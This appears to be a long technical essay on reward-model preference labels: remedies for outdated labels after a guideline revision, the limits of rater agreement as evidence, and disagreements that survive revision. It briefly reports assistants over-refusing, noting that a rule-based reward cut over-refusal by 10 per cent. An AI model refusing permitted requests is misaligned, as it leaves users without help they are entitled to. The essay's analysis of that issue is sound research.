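Discarding all the old labels is simple and leaves no trace of the old rule in the data, but it also throws away about 43,400 labels that are still as accurate as before. Preference labels lose value as the assistant changes, unlike a linguist's labels on newspaper articles, so the loss is smaller than it sounds. If the company was going to collect 50,000 new comparisons anyway, it may lose little by discarding the old ones.

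Relabelling costs a fifth as much here, and it keeps the prompts and responses. The difficulty is finding the items that need new labels. Selecting by subject works for a rule about medicine but would work badly for a rule about tone, which could matter on any prompt.

A reward model could help find labels that may be wrong. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses an independent reward model to score both responses in several public preference datasets. In a noticeable number of pairs, the response the original annotator had rejected scored higher, and the paper treats these labels as potentially wrong.

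An independent reward model would miss many labels that are wrong only under the new guidelines, because it scores responses by different criteria. A developer could instead train a small reward model on version 2 labels alone, use it to score the old pairs, and send raters the pairs where its scores contradict the old label. The model's mistakes would cause some unnecessary relabelling but wouldn't put wrong labels in the data, since a rater makes the final choice. Raters should also relabel a random sample of the unflagged pairs, to estimate how many affected labels the model missed.

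Down-weighting needs no new labels, but it works poorly when a rule has been reversed. In the ibuprofen example, the reward model scores B above A only once an old label counts for less than 0.57 of a new one. To reduce the pooled share for A to 20 per cent, each old label would have to count for only 0.07, which nearly discards it. Applying that weight to the whole dataset would also waste the old labels on poems and spreadsheets. Down-weighting makes more sense when old labels are somewhat less reliable in general, for example because raters were still learning the task.

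In theory, the most appealing remedy is to include the guideline version in the reward model's input. The developer adds a short tag, such as "guidelines 2.0", to the text of each example. The model could then learn to favour A under version 1 and B under version 2, and the developer would use the version 2 tag when training the assistant. The reward model would still learn what the two versions have in common from the old labels.

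Sparrow, a dialogue assistant that DeepMind described in 2022, is a partial precedent for giving a reward model the guideline version as an input. According to Mu and colleagues, its developers trained a reward model that took a rule as an input and detected whether a response broke it. That shows a reward model can judge responses by a rule it is given, but a version number contains much less information than the text of a rule, so the model has to learn what "2.0" means from the labels.

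The reward model may learn the wrong meaning for the version tag. If the version 2 labels cover ibuprofen but no herbal remedies, the model may keep applying the old rule to herbal remedies. It may also ignore the tag if all the version 2 labels come from comparisons of the new assistant's responses, because writing style would predict the labels just as well. The relabelled anchor set is useful training data here because it contains the same pairs under both tags, sometimes with different winners, and the model can predict those differences only by using the tag.

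A brief search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that compared these remedies on preference labels from different guideline versions. The reasons for choosing one remedy over another therefore come from arithmetic and general experience with training data.

Mu and colleagues tested another approach, which leaves the old labels alone and corrects the reward afterwards. They took the reward model trained on outdated safety data and added their rule-based reward, which follows the current rules. The resulting assistant was safer and over-refused 10 per cent less. The method needed very few new human labels, but they warn that it is harder to apply to subjective qualities, such as how good an essay is, where the rules are hard to write down.

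A developer with well-kept records could run the missing comparison itself. It would set aside perhaps 1,000 version 2 labels as a test set, half of them on prompts the new rule affects, and train one reward model with each remedy on the remaining data. It would also train one on the same data without any correction, to measure how much harm simple pooling does. Accuracy on the affected prompts would show which remedy had removed the old rule's influence, and accuracy on the other prompts would show how much useful data each remedy had wasted. Even the best reward model would score well below 100 per cent, because the raters who supplied the test labels don't fully agree with one another.

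## What revision does to agreement, and what agreement shows

Teams usually judge a guideline revision by whether raters agree more often afterwards. Agreement often rises, sometimes steeply, but the new wording may explain little of the increase, and raters who agree more aren't necessarily choosing better responses.

### Agreement after each round of revision

Some of the fullest measurements come from management research. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) describes SILICON, a workflow for labelling text, and reports kappa for every attempt at every sample. Three undergraduate research assistants worked on each task. They started from preliminary definitions, labelled a sample separately, discussed their disagreements, and labelled the same items again in a different order. Once they agreed often enough, they moved on to a new sample. When they reached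 the required agreement on their first attempt at a new sample, they stopped repeating the process and labelled a larger one.

The table gives the average kappa among the three assistants for three of the tasks, with the number of items in brackets. In the first task, the assistants sorted business proposals into six categories. In the second, they marked which attributes a product review mentioned, such as price or durability. In the third, they labelled the intent of each turn in a customer service chat, for example as a complaint or a factual question.

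| Stage | Business proposals | Product reviews | Chat intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1, first attempt | 0.46 (50) | 0.16 (67) | 0.13 (81) |
| Sample 1, second attempt | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Sample 1, third attempt | – | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Sample 2, first attempt | 0.40 (49) | 0.38 (65) | 0.53 (101) |
| Sample 2, second attempt | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Sample 3, first attempt | 0.51 (50) | 0.69 (65) | 0.55 (100) |
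| Larger sample | 0.53 (109) | 0.57 (180) | 0.61 (195) |

On the business proposals, kappa nearly doubled after one discussion, then fell to 0.40 on new proposals, below where the assistants had started. If we count only items that were new to them, kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.53. That gain could easily be due to chance. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) estimated from a pilot that kappa has a margin of error of about 0.1 either way when two people label 50 items.

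The gains on reviews and chats are too large to dismiss like that. But the stopping rule still inflates agreement in the last small sample, because a team that stops as soon as a sample passes is more likely to stop on an easy or lucky one. Kappa on the reviews was 0.69 in the sample that ended the process and 0.57 in the larger sample. OntoNotes' 50-sentence test had a similar weakness.

More discussion didn't always improve agreement either. In a task about how product descriptions create a sense of connection, kappa fell from 0.61 to 0.45 when the assistants labelled the same 50 pages again.

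The table also can't show what the written guidelines achieved, because the assistants wrote them up only after the last small sample. Until then they worked from a shared understanding they had built up in meetings.

A direct comparison of two written versions can be just as hard to interpret. *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (2024) reports agreement under guidelines from 2018 and under a major revision from 2021. When raters grouped utterances into exchanges, agreement under the 2018 guidelines ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 in the first round and reached 0.93 in the second. The highest figure under the 2021 guidelines was 0.85. The revision therefore appears to have raised or lowered agreement, depending on which 2018 round is used for comparison. The 0.93 came from six people labelling one conversation, while the 0.85 came from three people and three conversations,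 so neither comparison isolates the effect of the wording. The revision was also meant to handle conversations about physical surroundings better, and the team might reasonably have accepted slightly lower agreement in return.

### How much a written rule can carry

OpenAI's summarisation researchers agreed with each other about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest pairs of summaries and 80 per cent on the easiest, according to Stiennon and colleagues. Their agreement rose to about 95 per cent on pairs they had discussed. A written rule that had the same effect on raters who weren't in the discussion would be very useful.

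Some of what people learn in a discussion can't go into a rule. One researcher may point out that a summary has confused two people in the post, which settles only that pair. Another may give way to a more confident colleague. Only reasoning that applies to other pairs is worth writing down. Stiennon and colleagues don't report how well the researchers agreed on the next pairs they saw.

A team could measure this with a small experiment. Its researchers would discuss 100 pairs, write down the rules they had used, and then separately label 100 new pairs. Colleagues who had only read the rules would label the same new pairs. Any drop in the researchers' agreement would show how much of the 95 per cent was specific to the discussed pairs. The gap between the researchers and their colleagues would show how much the written rules failed to convey.

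Cheng and colleagues did something close to the second half of that test. They gave the finished guidelines to three other research assistants who had not helped develop them. These newcomers agreed with each other less than the developers did on all six tasks. On chat intent, their kappa was 0.23, while the developers had gone from 0.13 to 0.61. If the newcomers would also have started at 0.13, they got about a fifth of the developers' gain from reading the guidelines. If the same fraction applied to OpenAI's summaries, a written rule would raise agreement from 73 per cent to about 78, not 95. The two tasks are too different for this to be more than a guess.

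The results of the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues are much more encouraging for written rules. The researchers randomly assigned 20 people each to the descriptive group, the prescriptive group and a control group, and all 60 judged the same posts.

| Group | What annotators received | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A question about their personal feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
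| Control | A question about criteria for hate speech, plus a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | The same question about criteria, plus detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The control group shows that telling people to apply criteria isn't enough to raise agreement. Annotators given only a short definition agreed no more often than those giving their own opinion, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. The detailed text accounts for the gain, and because instructions were assigned at random, practice or better annotators are unlikely explanations.

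The text worked so well here and so poorly for chat intent because the hate speech task had one yes-or-no question, while the chat task had ten labels and allowed several per turn. A preference comparison also has two possible answers, but the rater has to weigh several qualities to choose one, so it may be closer to the chat task in difficulty.

The results from Lee and colleagues support the same conclusion. Six pairs of researchers each wrote guidelines for rating chatbot responses on five-point scales for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Crowd workers then applied each set of guidelines to 400 responses. The team accepted only workers who had matched the researchers on a trial batch, with an average kappa above 0.7. Even so, workers using the first pair's guidelines had a kappa with each other of 0.37 on appropriateness, 0.19 on humanlikeness and 0.09 on information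 content.

Workers using the fourth pair's guidelines had the highest agreement, with kappas between 0.46 and 0.56. The researchers who wrote those guidelines had never reached the project's target of 0.7 with each other, though the first pair had. This is only one case, and the workers differed too, but it suggests that researchers can agree with each other without having written guidelines that other people can follow.

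### Rises that have nothing to do with the wording

Changing the items can change the agreement rate a lot. OpenAI's hardest pairs were two summaries by the same model after reinforcement learning, while its easiest paired a summary from an earlier model with one written by a Reddit user. If a shared pool were half hard pairs and half easy ones, agreement would be 72.5 per cent at the researchers' rates. If easy pairs made up three quarters of the next pool, agreement would be about 76 per cent, even with the same people following the same rules.

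Combining labels has a similar effect. In OpenAI's data, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72 per cent of the time, and the majority choice of three raters agreed with them 77 per cent of the time. If raters and researchers each pick the better summary 83 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, any two of them will agree on 72 per cent of pairs, and a majority of three raters will agree with a researcher on 78 per cent. The 5-point gain in OpenAI's data could therefore come entirely from individual raters' mistakes being outvoted. A developer that started collecting three labels per pair at the same time as it issued new guidelines might credit the guidelines for a gain that came from combining labels.

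Dismissing raters also raises agreement automatically if they are the ones who disagree most. Say eight of ten raters agree with each other 76 per cent of the time, and the other two agree with everybody only 60 per cent of the time. The average across all pairs of raters is 70 per cent, and dismissing those two raises it to 76 per cent. The developer can't tell from the rise whether the two were careless or the only ones reading a rule correctly.

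A more consistent dataset doesn't always train a better model. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the labels of workers with poor agreement rates, the reward model didn't improve. Labels that raters had marked with low confidence were less useful than the others, but including them still improved the reward model. Noisy labels contain some information, and removing them leaves less data to learn from.

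OpenAI chose the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data with a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful responses. To see whether its results held for other people, it hired a second group from the same vendors without the test. Oddly, the unscreened raters agreed with each other more often, 77.3 per cent of the time (±1.3 points) against 72.6 per cent (±1.5 points) for the screened ones.

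If those margins are standard errors, the gap is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it probably isn't all luck. OpenAI doesn't explain it. The unscreened raters may have had easier comparisons, for example between models of very different quality. The screened raters may have noticed subtle harms and disagreed about how much they mattered, while the others missed them. Or the unscreened raters may have relied on the same obvious cue, such as length.

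If OpenAI had switched from the first group of raters to the second when it issued new instructions, agreement would probably have risen by several points even if the new instructions had no effect. Someone looking only at agreement might also have concluded that the screening test was a mistake.

### When raters agree on the wrong thing

Validity is the extent to which labels measure the quality they are supposed to measure. Raters can agree nearly perfectly on labels that have little validity, and a guideline revision can increase agreement while making the labels less valid.

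In a study by Lee and colleagues, two pairs of researchers relabelled the same items after each discussion until their average kappa passed 0.7. All of them had started from the same definition, "the amount of information conveyed by an output", but each pair settled hard cases in its own way. One pair scored information content by how specific a response was, while the other counted sentences and also considered whether the facts were correct. Researchers agreed better with their own partner than with members of the other pair.

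The pairs had never communicated, yet they agreed relatively well on appropriateness, or whether a response suited the conversation, presumably because they already had much the same idea of what that meant. Having two teams develop guidelines separately is therefore a useful test. If their labels differ, at least some of the agreement within each team comes from its private rulings.

Counting sentences is attractive because anyone can do it consistently. To see what it can cost, suppose that two raters each choose the more informative response with probability *a*. Their agreement rate is then

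$$P(\text{agree}) = a^2 + (1-a)^2 + 2c$$

where *c* is the covariance between their being right, which is positive if they tend to be right and wrong on the same pairs. Cheng and colleagues derive a similar formula for a language model's agreement with human labels, and warn that agreement can rise because the two have begun to make the same mistakes.

Two raters who are each right 80 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, so that *c* is zero, agree on 68 per cent of pairs. Suppose the developer then tells them to prefer the response with more sentences, which is the more informative one in 75 per cent of pairs. If both count correctly, they agree on every pair, but their labels are right 75 per cent of the time, down from 80.

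Suppose the developer notices and replaces the sentence rule with a good description of what counts as informative. The raters are now right 85 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent again. Agreement falls from 100 to 74.5 per cent, so anyone who judged the revision by agreement alone would reverse it.

Examples in the guidelines can have the same effect even when nobody has written a bad rule. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 language-understanding benchmarks whose items were written by crowd workers who had read instructions with examples. The examples often followed a recognisable pattern, and the workers copied it, so it was over-represented in the data. This made models look more capable than they were, and the models struggled with items that didn't fit the pattern.

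Raters choose between responses instead of writing them, so the finding doesn't transfer directly. Still, if the winning response in every worked example happens to use bullet points, some raters may start to favour them. The reward model would learn this habit and probably still do well on held-out comparisons, because the raters who labelled those had read the same examples. A developer could check by writing two sets of examples for the same rules and giving each set to half the raters. If the halves choose differently, the raters are learning something from the examples that isn't in the rules.

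### What would show that a revision helped

A convincing test needs fresh items, new raters and a look at the model that the labels produce.

The developer should finish editing before choosing the fresh items, because a batch that prompts further changes to the wording can no longer test that wording. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), which sets out a protocol for labelling what AI agents do when they use software tools, follows this order. Its developers froze the protocol at version 0.5, then had two isolated runs apply it to a new batch. The runs recorded 499 and 491 actions, and their labels scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure of agreement. The paper fairly describes this as a result about repeatability, since two runs that misread the protocol in the same way would score equally well.

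New raters matter because people who attended the discussions can follow rules that were never written down. New raters are also useful for testing models. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) tested models on work by annotators who hadn't contributed to the training data, and found clear signs in two of three datasets that the models had learned individual annotators' habits. It recommends using different people for training and test data.

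For a preference project, the developer could run the same control-group test as in a disagreement audit, but with new raters. The people responsible for the assistant's policy would also choose the better response in each pair, without seeing the raters' labels. Comparing how often raters agree with each other and how often they match these choices helps show whether higher agreement comes from clearer wording or from a shortcut the raters share.

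| Agreement under the new text | Match with the policy owners' choices | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | The text conveys the intended standard better |
| Higher | The same or lower | Raters share a shortcut or a misreading |
| Lower | Higher | Raters have stopped using a shortcut they used to share |
| The same or lower | The same or lower | The revision didn't help |

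The policy owners' choices aren't a perfect standard, since OpenAI's own researchers agreed with each other only 73 per cent of the time. It would help to have several policy owners decide each pair, and to use ones who didn't write the new text, because people will tend to choose whatever their own text recommends.

To test the effect on the model, the developer would train one reward model on labels from each version of the guidelines, then train an assistant with each reward model. Both versions should get the same budget rather than the same number of labels. If comparisons take 50% longer under the new guidelines, the money that bought 10,000 labels under the old ones will buy only about 6,700, and the new labels have to be good enough to make up for the smaller number.

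Judging the two assistants fairly is difficult, because raters who use the new guidelines will favour the assistant that learned from them. Cheng and colleagues had a similar problem. They had GPT-4o label text under the existing guidelines and under their refined ones, and its kappa with the human labels was between 0.1 and 0.5 higher under the refined guidelines. However, those labels came from the human assistants who had developed the refined guidelines. The result is good evidence that the written guidelines conveyed these assistants' interpretation to GPT-4o without the help of their meetings, but not that their interpretation was better.

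A fairer comparison would use measures that neither version of the guidelines defines, such as how many factual claims turn out to be false, or which assistant people prefer after using both for a week. No developer appears to have published such a comparison for two versions of its preference guidelines. Training two assistants for every revision would cost too much, so the comparison makes most sense for changes that affect a large share of prompts. For a small change, such as a new line about dead links, fresh response pairs and a few new raters would probably be enough.

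## Disagreements that remain after repeated revision

Clarifying a guideline can resolve disagreements between raters who interpret it differently. But raters can also understand a guideline the same way and still disagree because they want different things from an assistant. A stricter rule, such as always preferring the shorter response, would keep those differences out of the labels, but users' preferences would still differ.

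No public preference dataset appears to follow the same kinds of prompt through several versions of the guidelines, so it is hard to know which disagreements would survive revision. The nearest evidence comes from other labelling work, where, for example, Cheng and colleagues' assistants still had kappas of only 0.53 to 0.61 on the larger samples for three of their tasks after repeated discussion.

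### Opposed preferences in two public datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what people disagree about when they compare responses. The researchers examined two datasets whose prompts came mainly from real users. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, either declaring a tie or choosing the better response and marking it as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers converted these scores into preferences, treating a one-point gap between two responses as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

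A pair counts as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

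| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
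| Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

These frequencies depend heavily on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why its annotators disagreed about safety refusals much more often.

The researchers also judged the causes themselves, using pairs that other people had labelled. When three of them independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58, so they often disagreed about why the annotators had disagreed. Length is an easy explanation to choose because two responses nearly always differ in length.

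The percentages come from two finished datasets, so they don't show how many of these disagreements would have survived a revision. One sentence about length in the guidelines might have settled many of the 38 per cent in MultiPref, though not necessarily well.

### What a rule would have to decide

One HelpSteer2 prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One response described itself as a robust, scalable server. The other displayed the text a database shows when it is waiting for a command. A rule could tell raters to prefer the response that fits the more likely reading of an unclear prompt, or to prefer one that asks what the user meant. Suppose 80 per cent of users want the database text. Giving everyone that text without asking fails one user in five, while asking delays all of them, so asking is better only if a wrong answer is more than five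 times as bad as an extra question. Raters can't work that out for every prompt, and a general rule will be wrong for some of them.

A rule about length can replace one disagreement with another. In the MultiPref dataset, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. If raters were told to "prefer the shorter response if both answer the question," they could argue about whether "it depends" is an answer. A word limit would end that argument, but it would be worse for people who wanted help choosing.

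Another user asked what concepts to include in a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refused. The other called the question fascinating and started discussing the politics, sociology and psychology involved. Here the rule would have to specify whether a fictional setting changes what the assistant may discuss, and how specific a partial answer can be before it becomes useful outside the game. With a strict rule, the assistant would turn away game designers, but people with other plans could use a game as an excuse if the rule were loose. The rule also wouldn't help when both responses refuse, as in a fifth of the diverging MultiPref pairs, where raters disagree about how the assistant refused.

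Rules for taste are even harder to write. Someone asked for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, and raters disagreed about which of two poems was better. The guidelines could require a regular metre, a minimum number of invented words, or a recipe that a cook could follow. Raters could check these and would agree more often. But the reward model would learn to favour poems that satisfy a checklist, which may not be the ones people enjoy.

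A dispute over contested values can involve a disagreement about what the question refers to. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. Guideline writers could favor either date, but the better rule here is surely to prefer a response that explains both.

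Explaining both sides doesn't always settle a disagreement. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49 per cent supported privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48 per cent favoured equal treatment regardless of race and religion. An assistant can describe both positions, but if a user asks which policy is fair, a rule against taking sides will disappoint people who think the answer is obvious. The developer has to decide whether that is better than choosing a side and disappointing half of them.

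### Is the disagreement noise?

Developers of reward models usually treat disagreement as noise around a correct answer and take the majority's choice. There is good evidence that part of it is noise. Errors in the responses contributed to between 14 and 24 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' diverging pairs, and some annotators may have missed those errors. In OpenAI's summarisation project, the majority choice of three raters matched the researchers' choice more often than a single rater's did, as we would expect if raters make independent mistakes.

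Averaging is less helpful when people want different things. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer a short answer and 40 per cent a long one. A majority of three randomly chosen raters will favour the short answer 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 will favour it about 98 per cent of the time. Adding raters makes the label more certain, but 40 per cent of users still prefer the long answer.

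Zhang and colleagues argue that in most disagreements between raters, either choice is reasonable. More than 75 per cent of the disagreements they analysed involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. They want training methods to preserve these differences instead of treating the minority as mistaken.

Chua and colleagues make a similar case using a different question. They asked 20 Malaysian participants whether responses were acceptable, with three people judging three responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by at least two people. Training towards a single winner would discard the other acceptable ones.

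That 79 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65 per cent. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. The count shows that people found several answers acceptable, but not that the answers reflect different cultural views. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that, though 20 people are too few to represent a country.

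### Labels without a settled preference

A third possibility is that some raters have no stable preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on decades of survey research. People often answer questions they have no opinion about, and they may form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If that happens in preference data, keeping every label preserves answers that the same person might not give tomorrow.

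In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' responses, one person scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and the model's greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. In 16.7 per cent of 281 comparisons between prompts with equivalent meanings, the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

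Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 (57 per cent) to the absence of any real attitude and 14 to preferences that people had constructed on the spot. Because the 57 per cent covers only these inconsistent cases, it doesn't mean that most preference labels reflect no real attitude.

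The classification is also partly circular. The researchers used the content of an exchange to decide its category, so they counted a large swing on a greeting as no attitude, but a large swing on whether Kanye West is a good role model as a constructed preference. This makes it unsurprising that they found non-attitudes mostly in generic exchanges. The scores may exaggerate the problem for preference comparisons, because choosing between two responses is probably easier than placing one on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgements, particularly between responses of clearly different quality, probably rest on stable preferences.

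PluriHarms gives reason to doubt that averaging harm ratings removes the noise in them. The more consistent half of its annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Errors equally likely in either direction would have moved the average much less.

Carelessness could also explain this pattern, even if inconsistent people are no more permissive than others. If many prompts deserve a score near 100, a careless annotator can only err downwards. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. They also say that nobody has established whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

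### Comparing raters with themselves

Asking the same raters to judge the same pairs twice would help to separate these explanations. Suppose each rater has some probability, *p*, of choosing the first response in a pair each time they see it. If their choices on the two occasions are independent given *p*, then

$$A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{others}} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

Here *A*<sub>self</sub> is how often raters repeat their own choice, *A*<sub>others</sub> is how often two different raters agree, and Var(*p*) measures how much raters' probabilities differ.

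Suppose two raters agree on 70 per cent of pairs. If raters also repeat their own choices only 70 per cent of the time, the variance between raters is zero, meaning they have no lasting differences. Their disagreement comes from mistakes, close calls, unsettled preferences or a rule that they interpret differently from one day to the next. If they repeat their own choices 90 per cent of the time, the variance is 0.10, and the differences between them are large and stable.

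Raters can still disagree consistently because each interprets a vague rule differently. The developer would therefore also have to ask, as in a disagreement audit, what the rule favours and what each rater prefers.

As with an anchor set, the repeat should come some weeks later. The developer could then run the same test on fresh pairs after each revision. If raters who were consistent with themselves still disagreed with each other after several clear versions of the guidelines, that would be good evidence of a lasting difference.

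### Objective and subjective pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives some idea of how far disagreement can be reduced by better annotation methods. It split pairs with verified human labels into objective and subjective ones, then relabelled them using four methods. The table shows how often each method matched the original labels.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
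| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| People and language models | 87% | 77% |
| People and language models, with similar labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

Every method did worse on subjective pairs than on objective ones. Using people and language models together, instead of people alone, raised agreement by 6 points on objective pairs but by only 1 point on subjective ones. This makes sense because tools can check facts and code but not tone.

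Adding similar labelled pairs helped more, raising agreement on subjective pairs from 77 to 84 per cent. Examples seem to convey a team's standard for cases that are hard to describe. However, the examples came from the same collection of human labels the team was trying to match, so the gain partly reflects how well the method copied earlier decisions and can't show that users would agree with them.

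The remaining 16 per cent also understates the disagreement, because the team prioritised objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded any pair whose better response an annotator couldn't determine. In some discarded pairs, both responses were requests to clarify a vague question and differed only in phrasing. The team concluded that some preferences are "inherently ill-defined or non-universal", even with a structured protocol.

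### What models learn from divided pairs

Unless a developer gives special treatment to pairs on which annotators disagree, the reward model will usually still favor one response. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on the majority's choice and others on every annotator's label, then tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

In MultiPref, training a reward model on every label made it less decisive in general, but no better at recognising the pairs that divide people. On pairs that annotators agreed about, its average confidence in its choice fell from 79 to 67 per cent. Training on every label should help in theory, because a reward model's penalty on an evenly split pair is lowest when the two scores are equal. But the model has to predict from the text alone which new pairs will divide people.

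The researchers measured that ability with AUROC, which is 1 if the model ranks every divided pair as more divisive than every agreed one, and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. The ordinary reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two much larger public models scored no higher than 0.49.

Language models acting as judges had similar trouble, treating a split among annotators much like a clear win. Using a prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, a judge named a winner in 73.8 per cent of MultiPref pairs on which annotators' preferences diverged and 73.1 per cent of pairs with a clear human preference. It named a winner in only 42.6 per cent of pairs that most annotators called a tie, so it could often recognise two equally good responses.

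When MultiPref annotators disagreed over whether an assistant should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the compliant response 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent. If a developer decided that its assistant should refuse whenever some raters consider a request unsafe, the assistant would lose points on the benchmark for following that policy.

### Ties, deletions, rulings and questions

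A tie option is easy to add, but it does little for a pair on which two raters have strong, opposite preferences, because neither will choose it. MultiPref's annotators had that option, and their preferences still diverged on 39 per cent of the pairs.

Developers can instead drop the divided pairs. HelpSteer2's original release dropped them, leaving about 10,000 of its 12,000 pairs. This makes the data more consistent, but users will still send similar prompts, and the reward model will have to score the responses using what it learned from other data. Zhang and colleagues recommend dropping divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This is easier to defend, because marking an assistant wrong isn't useful when the benchmark has no right answer for the prompt. Developers would still need a separate test of how the assistant handles those prompts.

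Raters can still disagree when a criterion is written for the specific prompt they are judging. For *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) wrote criteria for individual prompts in a benchmark covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students then judged each pair by its criterion, with ties allowed. The team discarded 23 per cent of the items because the criteria were invalid, and then another 15 per cent because the students' preferences conflicted. Some of those conflicts may have come from mistakes or from badly worded criteria that got through the first check.

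Rulings of this kind may also help the reward model. In early experiments, the Skywork team found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach reward models irrelevant cues, such as text format. Specifying the intended preference for each pair helped avoid this. The team published no figures and called the findings under-studied. It also warned that annotators who follow set criteria may not fully capture minority preferences.

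When a prompt is unclear, the assistant can ask the user to clarify. This is often the most sensible way to decide something like how long a report should be, because the rater doesn't know what the user wants. Asking makes less sense for a dangerous request, where the user's preference is already clear.

Developers who rely on model judges may train their assistants to stop asking clarifying questions. On a set of underspecified prompts, Zhang and colleagues' judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification. They also found six unclear prompts in the WildBench benchmark where one model had asked a question, and its response lost on five of them. These results reflect only a model judge's scores and choices, and users might prefer to be asked, especially if a wrong guess would waste an hour of their time.

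### Training on the spread of labels

The remaining option is to have the reward model predict how much people will disagree. Instead of one score, it gives each response an average score, μ, and a spread, *s*. A response that everyone finds mediocre has a small spread, and one that some people love and others hate has a large one. If raters' scores for the two responses are independent and normally distributed, then

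$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the fraction into a probability.

Zhang and colleagues trained a version of this model on the full range of labels, including ties and the strength of each preference. Its AUROC was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, compared with 0.46 and 0.48 for ordinary models trained on the majority's choice. It predicted individual annotators' choices about as well as the ordinary models did. A model that predicted the whole distribution of HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores reached 0.65. Despite these improvements, a developer who used such a model to find divisive pairs would still get many false alarms.

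Choices between responses don't contain enough information to determine both the average and the spread of each response's score. If two average scores differ by 1 and the denominator, which is calculated from the spreads, is 2, the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response is Φ(0.5), or 69 per cent. Doubling every average and every spread leaves that probability unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds two labels per response, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and above a high one. These thresholds, or anchors, fix the scale. In the experiments, an outside reward model or language-model judges supplied the labels.

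The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on a small Llama model. RewardBench tests chat, safety and reasoning, while PPE Preference consists of people's choices between chatbot responses.

| What the model learned from | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE Preference | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of raters choosing each response | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
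| Majority's choice | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Share of raters, with a predicted spread | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| The same, plus anchor labels from an outside reward model | 82.1% | 56.3% | 82.7% | 63.0% |

Predicting a spread made little difference by itself. The anchor labels produced large gains on RewardBench, but they also added another model's evaluation of every response, so the gains don't come only from preserving disagreement. On PPE Preference, the model trained on MultiPref was less accurate with the anchor labels.

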